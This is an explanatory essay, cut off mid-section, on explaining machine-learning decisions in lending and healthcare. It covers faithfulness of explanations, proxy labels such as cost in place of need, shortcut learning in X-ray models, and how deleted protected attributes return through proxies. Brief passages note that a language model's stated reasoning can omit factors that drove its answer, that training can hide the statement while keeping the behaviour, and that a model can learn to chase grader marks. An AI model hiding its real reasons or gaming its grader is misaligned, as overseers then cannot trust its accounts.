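# Explaining machine-learning decisions in high-stakes settings, and why the real reasons can be hidden

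## What counts as an explanation of a model's decision?

A machine-learning model is a computer program that learns its decision rule from past examples instead of a programmer's instructions. Lenders, employers, hospitals and courts use such models to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview, a treatment or release from custody. An explanation of one of these decisions is an account of why the model produced that output for that person. The study of such explanations is called "explainable AI" or "interpretability". *Beware of "Explanations" of AI* (Martens, Shmueli and colleagues, 2025) traces it back to MYCIN, a medical system of the 1970s with a built-in explanation component.

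The Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulate British finance, surveyed 196 firms and found that 86% used AI, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). The figure covers all kinds of AI, including AI for back-office work, so it doesn't measure how many firms use models to judge their customers.

### From past loans to a rule

Take a bank that wants to predict who will repay. For each past borrower it holds a row of *inputs* (or features), say age, yearly income and current account balance. It also holds a *label*, the outcome it wants to predict: 1 if the borrower repaid, 0 if not. The model is a function f that turns a person's inputs x into a number f(x), here an estimated probability of repayment. A *loss function* puts a price on each error. Under squared loss, (y − f(x))², an estimate of 0.9 for a borrower who did repay costs 0.01, while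 the same estimate for a borrower who defaulted costs 0.81. *Training* is the search for the version of f with the lowest average loss over the n past borrowers:

average loss = (1/n) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) calls this empirical risk minimisation. "Learning", in this field, mostly means optimisation of this sort.

*We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) describes a hypothetical 32-year-old who earns $50,000 a year, has $4,000 in her account and is denied a loan. Suppose that f gives this new applicant 0.72 and that the bank lends only at 0.80 or above. That comparison is the whole decision. Nobody wrote down a reason, and the training data contained none. Training finds which inputs go with which labels, not why they go together. *The Mythos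 of Model Interpretability* (Lipton, 2018) gives the example of an image classifier trained on pictures in which the only orange objects are basketballs. The classifier may label everything orange a basketball, which would score well on similar pictures but mislabel an orange.

Whether a person can read the resulting rule depends on the form of f. If f multiplies three inputs by three weights and adds the results, the rule fits on a card. Many models in use are much more complex. A random forest combines the outputs of many decision trees, often hundreds, and a neural network passes the inputs through many layers of learned numbers. The optimisation set these numbers after the developers chose the general form of the function and the loss. The developers can print all of these numbers and still be unable to tell the applicant why she got 0.72.

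People call such a model a black box. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, notes that the term can mean a function too complicated for any human to understand or one that its owner keeps secret. A lender can face both problems at once, because it often buys its model from another company. The law firm Lewis Silkin's *Key Lessons From The Bank Of England And FCA's 2026 Survey* (2026) reports that third parties supplied 53% of the AI systems that firms in the British survey rated as highly material to their business. In the 2024 edition, nearly half of the firms using AI said they had only a "partial understanding" of it, according to Finextra's *AI adoption in UK FS sector grows but understanding lags*.

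### High stakes, and who is asking

Machine learning developed on problems where single errors hardly matter. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) lists handwriting recognition, image classification and online advertising as examples. Training improves a model's average performance, which is what an advertiser cares about. A setting is *high-stakes* when one wrong output can deprive a particular person of liberty, health or livelihood, however well the model performs on average.

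Accuracy also leaves out things that people care about. An employer wants a hiring model to pick productive staff lawfully and ethically, but nobody knows how to write legality or ethics into a loss function. Lipton argues that people demand explanations because a model's score on test data doesn't capture everything that matters to them.

People ask different questions about a decision depending on who they are. In an example from *Counterfactual Explanations and Algorithmic Recourses for Machine Learning* (2020), a bank refuses Alice a mortgage, and she wants to know why and what she could do differently next time. "Your credit score was too low" answers the first question but not the second. A *counterfactual* explanation is more useful for the second because it names a change that would have altered the outcome. In the standard example, from *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening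 the Black Box* (2017), an applicant learns that an income of £30,000 led to the refusal of a loan and that £45,000 would have secured it. Alice may also want to contest the decision, in which case she needs to know whether it rested on a mistake.

The question "why?" is ambiguous. Martens and colleagues separate "why did the system deny me credit" from "why am I not credit-worthy". Describing the function f answers the first question, but f may be a poor guide to the second, which is about the world, because a model can predict well from things that merely accompany the causes of default.

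The person making the decision, such as a doctor with a risk score, must settle whether to rely on the model in the case at hand. *Human-Centered Explainable AI (XAI)* (2021) suggests that the doctor needs a general explanation of the system when she starts using it, and an explanation of its reasoning on the individual case when she treats a patient. Auditors and regulators want to know whether the model's rule is lawful across everyone it affects, which no single case can show. Developers want to find faults. Preece, Harborne and colleagues (2018), in *Stakeholders in Explainable AI*, borrow a distinction from software engineering: developers mostly ask whether they built the system correctly, while users and critics ask whether it is the right system.

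In practice, explanations of individual predictions have mostly benefited developers. Interviews for *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* (2019) found that the readers were overwhelmingly engineers and data scientists checking models before release, and that the people affected by the decisions seldom saw the explanations.

These purposes can also conflict. A bank that tells an applicant the exact income she needed reveals its lending threshold. A bank with something to hide can also choose which true statements to make. Martens and colleagues describe a woman who is refused a loan and told she would have got it if she had earned more, been in her job ten years longer and asked for $100,000 less. This is true, but the bank has left out that the model would also have approved her if she had been a man and nothing else had changed.

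### What "interpretable" has meant

The obvious remedy for a model nobody can read is an interpretable one, but "interpretable" has no agreed meaning. Lipton reviewed the research literature and found that researchers called their models interpretable without defining the term, and that they meant different things by it.

The strictest sense is *simulatability*, which means a person could use the inputs and the model's numbers to work through the whole calculation in reasonable time. A loan officer with a pencil could do this for the three-weight rule. A weaker sense, *decomposability*, requires only that each part have an intuitive meaning, so that one weight stands for income and another for age. Lipton warns against relying on this too heavily. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the inputs also include old age or immune deficiency,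 so someone who knows what the weight stands for can still easily misread it.

*Algorithmic transparency* concerns the training procedure. Mathematicians can prove that training a linear model, which adds up weighted inputs, settles on a single solution, but they have had no such general guarantee for deep neural networks. Knowing this is useful, but it would not help the applicant with $4,000 in her account understand the model's decision.

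By these definitions, linear models are not always more interpretable than neural networks, despite the popular claim that linear models are interpretable and neural networks are not. A linear model with thousands of heavily engineered inputs is too complex for anyone to work through by hand, and a compact neural network may be easier to follow. Lipton adds that human decision-makers meet none of the three standards. We cannot inspect how a loan officer's brain reaches a decision. The officer can explain it afterwards, but the process that produces the explanation may be separate from the one that produced the decision.

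A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of a trained model's decision, produced by a method separate from the model's own computation. It might be a sentence, a highlighted image, a similar past case or a score for each input. An *inherently interpretable model* is simple enough for a person to read its whole decision rule directly, which is close to what Lipton calls simulatability.

Rudin argues that high-stakes decisions call for inherently interpretable models. Her first objection to post-hoc explanations of a black box is that they must be wrong somewhere, because an explanation that matched the model completely would itself be the model, and the black box would be unnecessary. An explanation that agrees with the model 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time, and the person reading it cannot tell whether it is wrong in their case.

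Matching a model's outputs is not enough to explain its decisions either. Rudin imagines a model that predicts re-arrest from age and criminal history, but not race. A second model could reproduce many of its predictions from race alone, because both inputs correlate with race in the data she has worked with. Anyone who took the second model as an explanation of the first would wrongly conclude that the first predicts arrest because a person is black.

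Defenders of post-hoc methods argue that these methods let people keep an accurate model and still learn something about it. Lipton cautions that a hospital may serve patients worse if it gives up predictive power to win doctors' trust. Rudin replies that there is often no such loss of accuracy, at least for tables of meaningful data such as credit records. Whether accuracy is lost is an empirical question, but post-hoc methods must also give true accounts of the model, and *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) finds few cases where they do so consistently.

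### Faithfulness and plausibility

*Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes two properties of explanations that researchers had been conflating. *Faithfulness* is how accurately an explanation describes what drives the model's output. *Plausibility* is how reasonable the explanation seems to a human reader. If a bank's letter gives "employment stability" as the reason for a rejection but the model has no such input, the explanation is plausible but unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible, as when an accurate account of a random forest makes no sense to the reader.

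Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a prediction of reoffending with an explanation, and assumes the explanation describes the model's actual reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may then be the worst possible outcome, because an obviously bad one would at least make the judge suspicious.

Asking people to rate an explanation cannot establish whether it is faithful, because anyone who understood the model well enough to judge would not need the explanation. Showing that people make better decisions with explanations does not establish faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a hypothetical system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the model when meaningful words were highlighted, and their decisions would improve, even though the highlights would not show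 how the model works.

Jacovi and Goldberg also argue that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable needs to be checked. Researchers once thought attention, the weights by which a language model combines information from different words, showed how the model reasoned, but later tests cast doubt on that. Jacovi and Goldberg also doubt that an explanation can be perfectly faithful to a model, since any explanation shorter than the model loses information. They would rather ask how faithful a method is, for which model and on which inputs, and whether that is enough for the purpose at hand.

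A reader can draw the wrong conclusion from a faithful explanation. Suppose the bank correctly tells the 32-year-old that a balance of $14,000 would have got her the loan. She plans to save $5,000 a year and reapply at 34. Günther and colleagues point out that she is assuming that being two years older makes no difference and that a balance above $14,000 would do at least as well. Both assumptions may hold for a simple model, but either can fail for a random forest, and she couldn't tell that from the bank's letter.

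Explaining an algorithm in more detail does not always help people judge its decisions. In *Credit where credit is due*, an FCA research note, Belton, Bogiatzis-Gibbons and colleagues (2025) asked 8,860 UK adults to accept or challenge an algorithm's decisions on five fictional credit applications, some of which contained errors. Each participant saw one of four types of explanation. Those who were told more about how the algorithm worked felt more confident in challenging its decisions but were worse on average at judging them. A plain overview of the data available to the algorithm worked best overall, although it made wrong data entries harder to spot. This was an online exercise with a simplified algorithm, so the four types may rank differently in real lending. The gap between confidence and performance matters most, because a bank that surveys its customers will measure only their confidence.

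An auditor cannot tell whether a model's decisions are fair by checking whether its explanations are faithful. In *SCM-based Fairness and Faithful Explainability for Legal Document Classification*, El Kacemi, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026) trained a language model to classify European Court of Human Rights cases, with and without a penalty on stereotyped associations. In all five training runs, the penalty made the explanations less faithful on one of two standard measures. It did not reduce disparities between demographic groups.

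### How the real reasons become hidden

Faithfulness matters most when someone would object to the true reason. A *disfavoured metric* is a quantity that a model's decisions track even though using it goes against the law, policy or the wishes of the model's overseers. Examples are race and, in a hospital that meant to rank patients by medical need, the cost of a patient's care. A *protected attribute* is a personal characteristic, such as race, sex or disability, whose use in decisions is limited by law. Some disfavoured metrics, such as cost, are not protected attributes. Indirect use also counts. Lipton notes that whether a hiring decision rests on race "directly or indirectly" bears on its legality.

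Such a reason can drop out of sight in three ways.

- **Spread over proxies.** When developers remove a forbidden factor, its influence can persist through many correlated inputs, such as postcode or shopping habits, none of which looks decisive by itself.
- **Omitted from stated reasons.** A language model can write out its reasoning before it answers, and that text can leave out a factor that changed the answer.
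- **Trained out of view.** Training that penalises a model for stating a reason, and not for acting on it, can remove the statement and leave the behaviour.

The real reasons for a model's decision can be hidden without anyone intending to deceive. If using postcode lowers the average loss, training will give weight to it. Lipton warns that developers who tune explanations to satisfy their audience may, "deliberately or not", end up with misleading ones that sound right. He compares this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination.

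## Why do models come to track a metric nobody endorses?

Training lowers the average loss on past cases, which depends only on how far the model's outputs are from the recorded labels. Any information in the inputs that helps to predict the label will lower the loss, whether or not anyone would accept it as a reason. This becomes a problem when developers train a model to predict a *proxy label*, a measurable outcome used in place of the one people care about, such as an arrest instead of a crime, or the money spent on a patient instead of how ill she is.

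### The best prediction is the average label

Take all the past patients who share the same inputs x. The model has to give every one of them the same number, c, although their labels differ. Call the average of those labels ȳ. The squared error over the group then splits into two parts:

average of (y − c)² = average of (y − ȳ)² + (ȳ − c)²

The choice of c has no effect on the spread of the labels around their own average. The remaining part, (ȳ − c)², is zero when c equals ȳ. So the best prediction for anyone with inputs x is the average label among people with those inputs, which statisticians write as E[y | x]. A flexible model with plenty of data gets close to it. (The log loss, which developers often use for yes/no labels, leads to the same place: the share of people with inputs x whose label was 1.)

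Now let the label be the cost of a patient's care, and split it into need plus a gap. Need is what proper treatment would cost, and the gap is negative for a patient who gets less care than she needs. The average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so

E[cost | x] = E[need | x] + E[gap | x]

and a model that predicts cost well has learned the gap along with the need.

Suppose Ruth and Diane each need $10,000 of care next year. Ruth gets all of it. Diane has no car and can't easily leave work, so she gets $8,200 worth. If their inputs are identical, the model's best prediction is $9,100 for both, with a squared error of 900² = 810,000 each. If the inputs also include missed appointments from last year, and Ruth missed none while Diane missed several, the model can predict $10,000 for Ruth and $8,200 for Diane, which reduces the error to zero.

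If a hospital offers extra help to everyone with a predicted cost above $9,000, both women qualify under the cruder model, but Diane loses her place under the more accurate one and only Ruth qualifies. If the models had been trained to predict need instead, both women's labels would have been $10,000, and using missed appointments would not have improved the predictions.

Medical care can also distort a label in the other direction. A well-known model rated pneumonia patients with asthma as low-risk because hospitals had treated them more intensively.

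A biased label does this kind of damage only if the inputs carry some information about whom it disadvantages. Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, tested biased labels together with proxies, meaning inputs that help predict group membership, on seven datasets on topics such as credit, reoffending and chest X-rays. They changed favourable labels to unfavourable ones for some members of a disadvantaged group, varied the strength of the proxies, and tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Biased labels combined with strong proxies could do far more harm than leaving the group out of the training data, the problem that laws and standards on AI discrimination tend to stress.

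### Cost in place of need

The best-documented real case has the same structure as Ruth and Diane's. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial algorithm that American health systems used to pick patients for care-management programmes, which give people with complex illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments. By industry estimates, tools of this kind scored about 200 million people a year in the United States. The researchers had the algorithm's inputs, scores and training objective, as well as data on the patients' later health. Outsiders almost never get this access. The inputs came from a year of insurance claims and included age, sex, diagnoses, medications and detailed costs, but not race. The algorithm was trained to predict each patient's total medical spending in the following year.

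The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. The hospital automatically identified patients for enrolment if their score was above the 97th percentile, and asked doctors to consider those above the 55th. Obermeyer and colleagues compared Black and White patients who had the same score. If the score measured need, the two groups should have been about equally ill. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A count of diagnoses depends partly on who gets to see a doctor, but Black patients also had worse physical measurements at the same score: higher blood pressure, more severe diabetes, worse kidney function, more severe anaemia and higher cholesterol.

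To see what this meant for enrolment, the researchers simulated a fairer cut-off by swapping healthier White patients just above the line for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients at the margin were equally ill. The Black share of the automatically identified group rose from 17.7% to 46.5%.

The algorithm predicted costs accurately for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995, and the two groups were similarly close among the highest scores. An auditor who checked predictions against spending would have passed it. The disparity arose because Black patients generated $1,801 less in costs per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses. Everyone in the study had insurance, so Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, jobs and childcare, as well as Black patients' lower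 trust in the health system and differences in how doctors perceive them.

An explanation of an individual patient's score would not have exposed any of this. A faithful explanation might have listed her diagnoses and last year's bills, which are sensible things to consider. It would not have shown that people with the same illnesses get different amounts of care, or that the algorithm was predicting care rather than illness.

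### What changing the label did

Obermeyer and colleagues then trained three new models on the hospital's data, with the same inputs, again without race, and differing only in the label. "Avoidable" cost here means spending on emergency visits and hospital stays. The table describes the patients each model placed at or above its 97th percentile.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
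|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The three models perform similarly on the usual measures, and a developer could have justified choosing any of them. Yet the Black share of the group nearly doubles from the top row to the bottom. Even the highest share is well below the 46.5% in the simulation, but the simulation sorted patients by illnesses they actually had, information that isn't available when a model makes its predictions.

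Doctors made the final enrolment decisions for most patients, but they corrected the score only slightly. Of the patients who enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with the same scores would have given 18.3%, a difference well within chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score would have given 26.9%.

The manufacturer repeated the analysis on its own dataset of 3.7 million insured patients and confirmed the bias. At equal scores, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. The researchers and the company then kept the inputs and the training process but replaced the label with an index that combined predicted health and predicted cost. The excess fell by 84%, to 7,758. Because only the label had changed, this is strong evidence that the original label caused most of the excess.

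### Shortcuts in medical images

The cost algorithm was trained on the wrong label, but a model trained on a reasonable label can still predict it from features that its overseers would reject. Researchers call this *shortcut learning*. Models trained on medical images are especially prone to it because nobody can list everything that an image contains.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks on chest X-rays from two American hospital systems. Radiology reports indicated pneumonia in 34.2% of the images from Mount Sinai and 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). The researchers measured performance by the AUC, the probability that a model scores a random positive case above a random negative one, which is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. A rule that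 ranked patients by hospital alone reached 0.861.

A neural network could identify the hospital system more than 99.9% of the time for images from Mount Sinai and NIH. One clue was a metal token that technicians place on the patient, but most regions of the image were enough alone. The pneumonia model scored 0.931 on new images from the two systems combined, but 0.805 on Mount Sinai's alone and 0.733 on NIH's alone, because knowing the hospital system doesn't help rank patients within it. It scored 0.815 on images from a third system, in Indiana.

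To test the cause, Zech and colleagues ran an experiment in the same study. They assembled sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital system, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5%. When both hospitals had the 5% rate, the model scored 0.739 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at NIH, it scored 0.899 on new patients from those hospitals and 0.641 in Indiana. The images in every set contained marks of the hospital they came from, but those marks became useful only when they predicted the label. Indiana had just 39 cases of pneumonia, so the scores there are imprecise, but the gain at Mount Sinai and NIH is far too large to be chance.

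The problem can arise even when all the training data comes from one hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the wards had more pneumonia. A network told the two departments apart without error. *Discovery of a Generalization Gap of Convolutional Neural Networks* (2021) found that models for detecting COVID-19 still used cues to an image's source even when the images were cropped to the lungs. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (2025) lists other known shortcuts, including scanner manufacturer and the marks that surgeons draw on skin.

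Chest drains show why a shortcut can matter even when it predicts well everywhere. Doctors insert a drain to treat a collapsed lung, so a model that relies on drains identifies patients who have already been diagnosed. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, cite an earlier model with an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. In their own tests of MedCLIP, a newer model trained on images and medical reports, the gap was much smaller, 0.840 against 0.812. They found signs of the shortcut inside the network, but their drain labels were unreliable. Three of the five images they inspected by eye were labelled "no drain" but plainly showed one.

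### Race in medical images

In *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022) trained neural networks to predict patients' self-reported race from medical images. The networks achieved AUCs of 0.91 to 0.99 on X-rays, 0.87 to 0.96 on chest CT scans and 0.81 on mammograms. Radiologists had generally assumed that nobody could tell a patient's race from an X-ray.

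The researchers mostly failed to find out what the networks were using. Body-mass index alone gave an AUC of 0.55, and age, sex, disease and body build together gave about 0.65. Removing the brightest parts of the image, such as bone, made little difference. In most cases the networks did almost as well with a ninth of the image as with the whole. They also succeeded on images filtered so heavily that the radiologists on the team could not tell they were X-rays. The signal seems to be spread across the whole image, which makes it hard to see or remove.

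The result does not hold for every kind of data. *Confounders mediate AI prediction of demographics in medical imaging* (2022) found that models predicted race much less accurately from heart ultrasound, apparently by using characteristics that happened to differ between the groups in the data. However, *Bias in vital signs?* (Velichkovska, Gjoreski and colleagues, 2025) reports that models can learn race or ethnicity from vital signs alone.

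Researchers trained all of these networks to identify race. Gichoya and colleagues did not test whether a model trained to find disease also uses race, although they wrote that models appear to do so. In principle, the mechanism is the same one Zech and colleagues demonstrated for hospitals. If the recorded rate of a disease differs by race in the training data, race predicts the label.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization*, trained thousands of disease models, froze the part of each network that processes the image, and measured how well a new output layer could predict the patient's age, sex or race from it. Models that allowed better predictions also tended to have larger differences in error rates between groups. For race and fluid around the lungs, the correlation was 0.71. This is suggestive, but the correlation is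 across models, and Yang and colleagues note that a model may encode race without using it. Differences between groups have also persisted in newer systems. *Demographic bias of expert-level vision-language foundation models in medical imaging* (2025) found that a leading chest X-ray model missed disease more often in Black, female and younger patients, and that its disparities were larger than those of board-certified radiologists.

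In *The Impact of Preprocessing Methods on Racial Encoding and Model Robustness*, Sutariya and Petersen (2026) give reasons for doubt. They trained a network to predict disease and could then recover race from it with an AUC of only 0.64, far below what Gichoya and colleagues got by training for race directly. They also cite earlier work in which disease models encoded race about as strongly as a network trained on everyday photographs, which was not trained to recognize race.

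In *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models*, Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues (2026) looked at the errors instead, testing 117 chest X-ray models at each of two hospitals. Within a hospital, no model ranked patients significantly better for one race than for another. But false-alarm rates differed significantly between races in 107 models at one hospital and 54 at the other. At the first hospital, the median difference was 12 false alarms per 100 X-rays that did not show the condition. Scores were higher overall for some groups, so using a single cut-off produced different false-alarm rates. The same pattern appeared when the image-processing network had random, untrained weights, so it can arise without the network having learned to recognise race.

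The evidence that disease models use the hospital is much stronger than the evidence that they use race. An experiment has shown that they use the hospital when it predicts the label. Information about race is available to the models, and their error rates differ by race, but neither fact shows that they use it.

### Goodhart's law

People often call all of this Goodhart's law. In 1975 the British economist Charles Goodhart, writing about monetary policy, observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once the authorities rely on it for control. The popular version is that a measure stops being a good measure when it becomes a target.

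Goodhart's law only partly fits the cost algorithm. Choosing the top 3% of patients by predicted cost does favour people whose spending is high for their level of illness, and if clinics learned that larger bills raised the score, they might bill more, which would further weaken the link between cost and need. But Obermeyer and colleagues found nothing of that kind, and the score predicted cost well. The law describes what happens to a measure under pressure, whereas cost understated the needs of Black patients before anyone trained a model on it. The law fits the pneumonia models even less well, because their fault lay in how they predicted their target. It better fits a language model that learns to seek high marks from its grader instead of doing the task.

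Monitoring for gaming or a decline in accuracy would not have revealed the fault in the cost algorithm, or in the pneumonia model at its home hospitals.

### When the proxy is the only label available

A developer can fairly reply that the true outcome is often not in the data. Health has no single precise measure, whereas insurers record the cost of every claim. Predicting cost was also normal practice. The Society of Actuaries compared ten leading algorithms by how well they predicted it, and saving money was one of the programme's aims. Other fields have the same difficulty. Obermeyer and colleagues mention policing models that predict recorded crime, which depends partly on where the police look, and hiring models that predict supervisors' ratings, which reflect the supervisors' prejudices. Ceccon and colleagues even call measurement bias inevitable.

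The reply justifies using a proxy, but not without checking it. The hospital's records already held diagnoses and laboratory results, and comparing them with the scores was enough to reveal the disparity. Developers can also train the same model on several plausible labels, as Obermeyer and colleagues did, and compare who is selected under each. When the label is sound but the model may be using the wrong features to predict it, Zech and colleagues recommend testing on data from a variety of outside hospitals. Lotfinia and colleagues suggest examining the cut-off for each group before retraining the model.

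These remedies have drawbacks. The patients ranked highest by the model that predicted chronic conditions accounted for 12.1% of spending, against 16.5% for those ranked highest by the cost model, so a health system that mainly wanted to save money would have had a reason to refuse the change. The new label is also a proxy, since a patient who never sees a doctor has no recorded conditions. And the check requires a better measure to compare the scores with, such as a blood test. A lender has no such measure for the applicants it turned away, because it never learns whether they would have repaid.

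## What happens when the disfavoured factor is removed or forbidden?

Deleting a forbidden factor from a model's inputs and retraining the model, an approach called *fairness through unawareness*, may not remove the factor's influence. If the remaining inputs carry information about the factor, the retrained model will use them to recover part of what the factor contributed to the predictions. The influence then comes through several ordinary-looking inputs, which makes the model's reasons harder to identify than before.

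### One coefficient becomes two

Suppose a lender trains a model to predict how much it will lose on each loan, and the best possible prediction is

2x + 3z

where x is the applicant's debt on a scale from 0 to 1, and z is 1 if she belongs to a certain ethnic group and 0 if she doesn't. Past losses on the group's loans may be higher for a bad reason, for instance because lenders charged its members more interest. The lender also knows whether each applicant lives in a certain district (p = 1 if so) and whether she shops at a certain chain of stores (q = 1 if so). Neither fact improves the predictions of a model that already has x and z, so both get a weight of zero.

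The lender now deletes z. The best prediction is still the average label among people with the same inputs, but the inputs are now x, p and q:

E[y | x, p, q] = 2x + 3 × E[z | x, p, q]

The last term is the share of group members among applicants with those inputs. Suppose that debt carries no information about membership and that this share is 0.1 + 0.5p + 0.3q. Then the best prediction is

2x + 3 × (0.1 + 0.5p + 0.3q) = 2x + 1.5p + 0.9q + 0.3

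The formula no longer includes the group, but district and shopping, which previously had no weight, now have substantial weight. Together, they add exactly three times the probability that the applicant belongs to the group.

| Lives in the district | Shops at the chain | Share who belong to the group | Added to the predicted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 10% | 0.3 |
| No | Yes | 40% | 1.2 |
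| Yes | No | 60% | 1.8 |
| Yes | Yes | 90% | 2.7 |

With z as an input, the model added 3 for every member and nothing for anyone else. Without z, it adds 2.7 for a non-member who lives in the district and shops at the chain, but only 0.3 for a member who does neither.

If the four rows are equally common, deleting z reduces the gap between the groups from 3 to 1.02, because the model now adds 2.01 for the average member and 0.99 for the average non-member. The fraction of the gap that remains equals the share of the variation in z that the other inputs can predict, which is 34% here and approaches 100% as the proxies improve.

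Better proxies for z also make the model more accurate. Deleting z raised the average squared error by about 1.5, and any further input that improves the estimate of z reverses some of that increase. A lender that adds hundreds of inputs to improve its predictions will therefore tend to restore the influence of the factor it deleted, whether or not anyone there intends to.

The weight can also move to an input that already had weight of its own, which statisticians call *omitted-variable bias*. In an example from *Fairness-aware machine learning* (2017), salaries follow the rule 1000 + 100 × education − 500 × ethnicity, and an analyst fits a model without ethnicity. If the share of minority workers at each level of education is 0.9 − 0.04 × education, the best remaining rule is 550 + 120 × education. A sixth of the apparent reward for education then comes from the penalty for ethnicity.

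### Redundant encoding

None of this depends on the model being linear. Let x now stand for all the remaining inputs, and suppose the deleted factor z can be calculated from them exactly, so that z = g(x). Then any rule f(x, z) can be rewritten as f(x, g(x)), which uses x alone and gives each person the same output as before. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, point out that the rewritten rule technically ignores the group, but argue that it should be no less legally suspect than the original.

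When the remaining inputs reveal a removed attribute, this is called *redundant encoding*. *Fairness Through Awareness* (2011) gives the example of someone's online history. Deleting the "sex" and "interested in" fields from a Facebook profile almost certainly does not hide that a man is gay, because an earlier study had found that the stated preferences of a man's male friends help to predict his own. Redlining is an older form of redundant encoding, in which banks refused services to whole neighbourhoods because the residents were poor or people of colour. The bankers knew they were using neighbourhood as a proxy for poverty or race, but in a learned model the encoding can have the same effect without anyone knowing that it exists.

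Lipton and colleagues concede that the other inputs are unlikely to encode a protected attribute exactly, but partial encodings are common. Ceccon and colleagues measured them by training a second model to predict the protected attribute from the rest of the data. On American census records, the AUC was 0.99 for marital status and 0.93 for gender. On chest X-rays, it was above 0.99 for gender. Race was much harder to predict, with an AUC of 0.69 on a well-known set of reoffending records and 0.68 on a second set of census data. The effect of deleting an attribute therefore varies widely between datasets.

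### Deleting the proxy as well

A developer who finds a strong proxy can delete that too. In *Use Privacy in Data-Driven Systems*, Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues (2017) show what can happen next, using the example of an imagined financial company that wants to find high-income customers without inferring who is married. Using about 48,000 census records, they trained a decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes/no questions, and left marital status out of the inputs.

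The tree relied heavily on an input called "relationship status", which was little more than a finer-grained version of marital status. Datta and colleagues removed that input and retrained the tree. The new tree's predictions were only weakly associated with marital status. However, one of its branches picked out people of one sex who were 31 or younger and had a capital loss of no more than $1,882.50. Together, these three conditions formed a new proxy for marital status, and the branch influenced the output.

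The new proxy scored 0.1 for its association with marital status and 0.1 for its influence, both on scales from 0 to 1. Datta and colleagues call this relatively strong, though the proxy only partly replaces the deleted input. It is also harder to spot. Anyone reading the original tree would have noticed an input called "relationship status", but in the retrained tree they would have to suspect that age, sex and capital losses together indicated marriage. Deleting all three inputs could have damaged the model, so the researchers altered only the part of the tree that contained the proxy.

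### How the reason becomes harder to see

*Proxy-driven opacity* is the loss of legibility that occurs when one factor's influence spreads over many correlated inputs. *Distill-and-Compare* (Tan, Caruana and colleagues, 2018), a paper on auditing secret risk scores, explains that a model trained without the protected attribute can still learn the bias in its labels from correlated inputs, such as income or education. The bias is then spread through the whole model "in a complex way" instead of sitting in one input, which makes it harder to detect and correct. Tan and colleagues think removing the attribute mainly benefits the organisation, which can wrongly claim that its model is unbiased.

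They argue this from how models learn, but did not measure how much harder detection becomes. The lender's formula gives some idea. In 2x + 3z, ethnicity has the largest weight, which anyone who looks at the formula will see. In 2x + 1.5p + 0.9q + 0.3, debt has the largest weight. Suppose that instead of two good proxies the lender has thirty weak ones, each of which raises the probability of membership by 0.03. Each gets a weight of 0.09, less than a twentieth of the weight on debt. An applicant with all thirty still has 2.7 added to her predicted loss, as before. If she asks for the main reason, the lender can truthfully say it is her debt. Deleting any one of the thirty inputs would barely change her result, so an auditor who tests them one at a time will find nothing notable. Datta and colleagues acknowledge that their detection method misses cases like this, in which many individually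 weak proxies have a strong combined influence.

An explanation can also leave out the protected attribute and yet apply to only one group. Sonna and Grastien (2025), in *On Explaining Proxy Discrimination and Unfairness in Individual Decisions*, use German credit records to describe Yahya, a man whom a model rates as a good risk. They define an explanation as a minimal set of facts that guarantees the same decision for anyone who shares them. Yahya's consists of his age, his savings, the duration of his last credit, the purpose of the loan (a car) and his marital status (single). It doesn't mention gender, but everyone in those records who was single and wanted a loan for a car was a man, so the explanation applies to none of the women in them.

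Sonna and Grastien prove more generally that wherever the data contain a link like this, one can construct two rules that make the same decision for every real applicant. Only the second uses gender, so only it fails the usual test for bias, which is to change an applicant's gender and see whether the decision changes. Because the test separates rules that treat real applicants identically, Sonna and Grastien count a decision like Yahya's as biased. Some of these links may be accidents of a particular dataset, since single women do buy cars, but a model trained on that dataset can still use them.

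### A parity goal combined with a ban

In all these cases the deleted factor returns because it helps the model predict. A model can also come to depend on proxies because its developers want to help a disadvantaged group but are not allowed to use group membership to do it.

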